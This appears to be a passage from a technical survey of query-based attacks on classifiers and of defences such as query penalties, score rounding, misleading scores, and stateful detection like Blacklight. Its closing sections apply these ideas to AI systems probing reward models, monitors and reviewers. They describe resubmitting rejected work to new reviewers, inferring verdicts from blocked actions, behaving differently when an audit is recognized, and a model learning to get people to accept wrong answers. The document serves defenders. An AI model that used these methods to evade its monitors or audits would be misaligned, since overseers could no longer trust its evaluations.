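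An optimizer can reduce its flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues modified RayS so that it made 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flagged queries but 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. The tradeoff was far worse for a search based on HopSkipJump, which reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplied unflagged ones by 350 to 1,400. That would be worthwhile only if a flagged query were roughly 1,000 times as harmful to the optimizer as an unflagged one.

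*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) works through an example with the social network X, which allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after about five to ten violations. An ordinary search would lose its account after about 20 posts. A search designed only to avoid flags might make 100 flagged posts and a million others. The flagged posts would use up 10 accounts, but an attacker who opened a new account each time they reached the daily limit would use about 400. The daily limit would then restrict the attacker more than the violation limit, so a defender needs both.

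Salmani and colleagues' search can use any relative weighting of flagged and unflagged queries, and its weighted query total was up to 40% lower than those of earlier searches. When a flagged query counted 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, ordinary bisection had a weighted total about 2.5 times that of their replacement for it. Raising the penalty for flagged queries therefore still increases a search's weighted total, but by less than the old query counts would suggest.

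Penalties also affect honest users, because the classifier sometimes flags harmless content. Someone whose harmless photographs set off the filter 1% of the time would reach a tenth violation after about 1,000 uploads.

### Coarser and slower answers

A defender can also reveal less with each answer. Returning only labels and withholding scores used to be a strong defense. In 2018, the median search by Ilyas and colleagues took more than 200 times as many queries without scores as with them. Liu and colleagues have since fooled ResNet-50 on more than half of the pictures within 50 queries, using only labels and counting any wrong label as a success. Withholding scores may still work well for other kinds of input, where label-only searches are less developed.

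Honest users lose useful information when they can't see the scores. A clinic that uses a classifier to sort scans may want a person to check the uncertain ones, and a label alone doesn't identify them. But the loss can be small. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, AI agents developed models just as well when they learned only whether each model beat the previous best.

Rounding scores hides some information from an optimizer while keeping the scores useful to honest users. Suppose a small change to an input moves its score by Δ, and the evaluator rounds to multiples of r. If Δ is smaller than r and the score is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding points, the rounded score changes with probability Δ/r. At Δ = 0.0005 and r = 0.01, 19 out of 20 small changes leave the rounded score unchanged, while an honest user can still tell 83% from 84%. The optimizer can respond with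 larger changes, but these give less information about the slope at any one point.

Rounding an evaluator's scores can make it harder to copy the evaluator for use as a surrogate, but the effect varies between models, so a defender has to test rounding on the particular evaluator. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) found that rounding to three or four decimal places severely hampered the copying of most decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests. For two of the trees, copying worked as well as it did without rounding until the scores had only two decimals. Rounding made no difference for trees that predict a number instead of a class.

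Delaying each answer limits the number of rounds but not the number of queries. With a one-day delay, the RIBA search on small pictures would take about 24 days if it submitted 8 changes at a time, and 13 days if it submitted 64. A set of queries fixed in advance would take a single day, however large it was. An honest author who revises a report five times would wait five days, so delay can slow honest users nearly as much as it slows an attacker.

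### Noisy and misleading scores

Noise hides small differences between scores. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the effect of noise depends on the ratio between the noise the defender adds to each input and the changes the attacker makes to explore. An attacker can average k repeated answers, but this reduces the noise only by a factor of √k. If the noise doubles, the attacker needs four times as many repetitions for the same precision.

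Other defences alter the scores to mislead the search. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes GCD, a method that keeps the top label but changes the scores so that their slope points away from the direction that would help the attacker. The paper compares GCD with five other defences, four of which are included in the table here. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 pictures on which two attacks succeeded within 1,000 queries. The last column gives the sum of the changes to a picture's scores, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

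| Defence | Accuracy lost | Square Attack | SignHunter | Change in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 99.0% | – |
| Noise added to the picture | 1 point | 80.5% | 66.5% | 0.11 |
| Noise added to the scores | 0.6 points | 64.1% | 38.8% | 0.26 |
| Random rescaling before the scores are computed | none | 47.3% | 21.1% | 0.33 |
| AAA, which reverses small differences in score | 0.1 points | 43.4% | 32.1% | 0.28 |
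| GCD | none | 30.7% | 14.5% | 0.58 |

Every defence here has a downside for honest users. GCD's total change of 0.58 means that it moves about 29% of the probability from some labels to others. The top label stays right, but anyone who relies on its confidence gets a distorted value.

These defences also leave the easiest pictures exposed, because misleading scores can't stop an exploit that needs hardly any feedback. Under GCD, the Square Attack's average query count over successful attacks fell from 112 to 11, because most of the pictures it still succeeded on needed only a few queries.

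An attacker who knows about the defence can also adapt to it. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) ran the Square Attack and three versions modified to allow for scores that might mislead them. They used 1,000 images that a WideResNet-50 network had classified correctly, and each search had a budget of 2,500 queries. The table gives the share of images that the network still classified correctly after each attack.

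| Defence | No attack | Ordinary Square Attack | Most damaging of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Weak noise on the picture | 97.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Stronger noise on the picture | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, linear version | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, sine version | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

The linear version of AAA looked best of the five defences against the ordinary attack but was the worst once the attacker adapted. Fu and colleagues' own method, which switches the scores between two misleading patterns, held up better.

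Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks against GCD on a transformer, and the more effective one succeeded 30.1% of the time. The ordinary Square Attack had already reached 33.8% in their main test of the same network, so 33.8% is the fairer figure for attack success against GCD.

The larger problem is that an attacker can ignore the scores and use only the labels. Fu and colleagues point out that their defence has no effect on label-only searches, because it never changes the label. In Javeri and colleagues' test, the Square Attack succeeded on 47% of images within 1,000 queries against a ResNet-50 defended by AAA. Liu and colleagues' label-only search succeeded on 97.5% against an undefended ResNet-50, with the same limits on queries and on the size of the change. AAA almost never alters the label, so it should barely slow that search.

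Noise on the input does affect labels, but it reduces accuracy. *Closing the Gap* (2023) suggests applying such defences only when the classifier's confidence is low, which might be enough to obstruct a search because searches spend much of their time near the boundary between labels. Most honest inputs presumably lie further away, but those near the boundary would still suffer the full loss of accuracy.

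### Detection as a race

A defender who watches for searches can stop a search before it uses up its query budget. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and, independently, the defender catches it with probability c. Being caught ends the search and cancels any success on that attempt. Let P be the probability that the optimizer eventually succeeds without being caught.

1. The first attempt is an uncaught success with probability p(1 − c).
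2. It fails unnoticed with probability (1 − p)(1 − c), and the optimizer is back where it started.
3. Therefore P = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − c)P, which gives

P = p(1 − c)/(p + c − pc).

When both chances are small, this is close to p/(p + c), so it depends mainly on the ratio of p to c. The table shows the effect of detection with and without a query budget for p = 0.1%.

| Chance of catching each attempt | No budget | 100 attempts | 10 attempts |
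|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

A budget of 100 queries adds almost no protection when detection is good, because the defender usually ends the search long before the optimizer reaches that limit. The budget provides most of the protection when detection is weak.

The result depends heavily on whether being caught ends the search. An attacker with 100 accounts can search on each one until caught, which at c = 10% raises the chance of at least one uncaught success from 0.9% to 59%. Detection also has to be fast enough. If someone reads the logs once a day, an optimizer that makes 100 attempts a day may finish its search before anyone reacts.

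In an adaptive search, the chance of success p changes with each query. If the search can't succeed before its m-th query, it reaches that query undetected with probability (1 − c)^(m−1), where c is the chance of detection per query. At c = 1%, about 37% of searches go undetected for 100 queries, but only about 1 in 23,000 does for 1,000. Detection is therefore most effective against long searches. If an exploit transfers from a surrogate on the first attempt, the defender has only one chance to notice it.

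The more queries an honest user makes, the more likely they are to set off a false alarm. If each honest query has a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm, a user who makes 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of at least one. A first alarm should therefore lead to a milder response than a ban, such as human review.

### Comparing queries over time

A single altered picture may look harmless, but a search usually submits many pictures that are nearly the same. *Stateful detection* keeps a record of past queries and looks for series of similar ones. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced the idea and trained a neural network to measure how similar two queries are. The original defense kept a separate history for each account, so it had the pooling problem described above.

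Blacklight, a detector from 2022, compares each query with the earlier ones from all accounts. It works as follows:

1. Add a secret random pattern to the picture's pixel values and round the results coarsely, so that most small changes disappear.
2. Cut the picture into overlapping strips of 20 to 50 consecutive values, and turn each strip into a code from which nobody can recover the original.
3. Keep 50 of these codes as the picture's fingerprint.
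4. Reject the query if more than 25 of its codes match those of any stored fingerprint.

A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes, and the time needed for a comparison hardly grows as the collection does.

In its developers' tests with eight search methods on four image tasks, Blacklight detected every search, usually after 2 to 8 queries, though the Boundary Attack took 18 to 42. When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, no search succeeded within 100,000 queries. Without Blacklight, HopSkipJump succeeded on 99% of ImageNet pictures, using an average of 12,402 queries. A version for text detected three kinds of search on their second query.

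Blacklight raised false alarms on 0.37% of a million varied ImageNet photographs, but on 1.74% of frames from videos of faces. Because it rejects single queries and doesn't close accounts, each false alarm denies an honest user one answer. Later searches have evaded Blacklight, including one by Liu and colleagues that it never detected in their tests.

Similarity alone can't distinguish a search from a security camera that submits one nearly identical frame after another. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* therefore groups similar queries, then tests whether their scores are correlated over time. An adaptive search leaves such a pattern because it chooses each query in response to earlier answers, which the camera doesn't do. The detector found all the attack sequences, with false alarms on at most 6% of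 harmless ones, compared with 42% for an earlier detector.

Even a 6% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If one user in 10,000 is running a search, the detector would flag that user along with about 600 honest ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate and shows that the trade-off between detection and false alarms is inherent in the method. A looser definition of "similar" catches more searches but also flags more honest series of queries.

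### What counts as a query for an AI system

AI systems often face the same overseers repeatedly, first reward models and tests during training, and then automated monitors and human reviewers in deployment. An exploit could arise from this repetition without anyone intending it, as happened when Wen and colleagues' model became better at getting people to accept wrong answers. The first step in budgeting or monitoring these interactions is to decide what to count.

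| Setting | One query | What carries the learning forward |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A response that a reward model, test or monitor scores | The model's updated weights |
| Choosing among trained models | A model that an audit passes or fails | The developers' decisions |
| Work without memory | A submission whose verdict the system sees | The current conversation |
| Work with memory | The same, added up over all sessions | Saved notes and files |
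| Work by several copies | The same, added up over all copies | Messages, shared notes and shared code |

Suppose an audit misses a certain flaw 10% of the time, and developers retrain and resubmit a model whenever it fails. If ten versions in a row have the flaw and the audit's errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes.

A monitor that blocks an action without stating a verdict still gives the system label feedback, because the system can detect that the action didn't happen. Clearing the system's memory resets the query count only if information from earlier queries can't reach it another way. When developers later train on records of the system's work, every verdict in those records also becomes a training query.

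### What to log

A useful log records each submission, the version of the evaluator, the answer the system could see, and any memory or copies of the system that could pass that answer on. Without the last item, nobody can tell which queries to count together.

Near-duplicates are the most direct sign of a search, and monitors should use the log to compare them across copies. But people and AI systems also submit near-duplicates when they revise honest work, and those revisions respond to earlier answers too. Checking whether submissions respond to earlier answers can therefore clear a security camera but not a diligent author. Recording the reason for each rejection helps distinguish honest revision from a search, because an honest revision normally changes the part that the reviewer objected to.

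Resubmissions of rejected work need to be counted separately, especially when they go to a different reviewer. If each reviewer independently approves a faulty report 5% of the time, a faulty report sent to ten reviewers in turn has about a 40% chance that at least one approves it. Attaching earlier rejections to the report removes much of the advantage of resubmitting, since the tenth reviewer then knows that nine others rejected it.

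The third sign is an approval rate that rises while results don't improve. Gao and colleagues measured the same gap between proxy and gold scores. It can reveal an exploit nobody has identified, but measuring it takes a fair number of careful checks. Suppose the share of approved work that is faulty rises from 5% to 10% between two months. With 200 pieces checked each month, the difference is only 1.9 times its standard error, which could be chance. With 500 a month, it is 3 times, which is unlikely to be chance.

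### Audits that stay out of the loop

Those careful checks stay informative only if the system can't learn from them. Suppose a separate evaluator audits n pieces of work, and none of its answers reaches the system or anyone who adjusts it. The system's behaviour then doesn't depend on the audit's answers, so the formula for fixed submissions to a test set applies: the measured fault rate is off by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2ε²n). About 1,060 pieces are enough for an error of at most 5 percentage points with 99% confidence, however many queries the system has made to its everyday overseer.

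In practice, someone usually acts on the results, and each decision lets a little information out. If developers have received k yes/no verdicts from repeated audits of the same material, they can have arrived at no more than 2^k different systems. Allowing for all of them raises the number of pieces needed to

n = (k ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2ε²),

where δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. At ε = 5 points, each verdict adds about 139 pieces, so ten verdicts raise the requirement from 1,060 to about 2,450. A detailed report on every fault would use up the audit much faster. Fresh material for each audit avoids this cost.

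The formula covers only sampling error. If the audit's evaluator makes the same mistakes as the everyday one, an exploit will work on both, even if the optimizer has never queried the audit. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest choosing an audit evaluator with a different training history. Careful human checks would be even more independent.

Once developers change a model in response to an outside audit, the next audit of the same kind is no longer entirely independent of the last.

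A system may also behave differently if it recognizes an audit from the questions, even if the answers stay secret. Auditors can reduce this risk by sampling at random from ordinary work the system has already finished.
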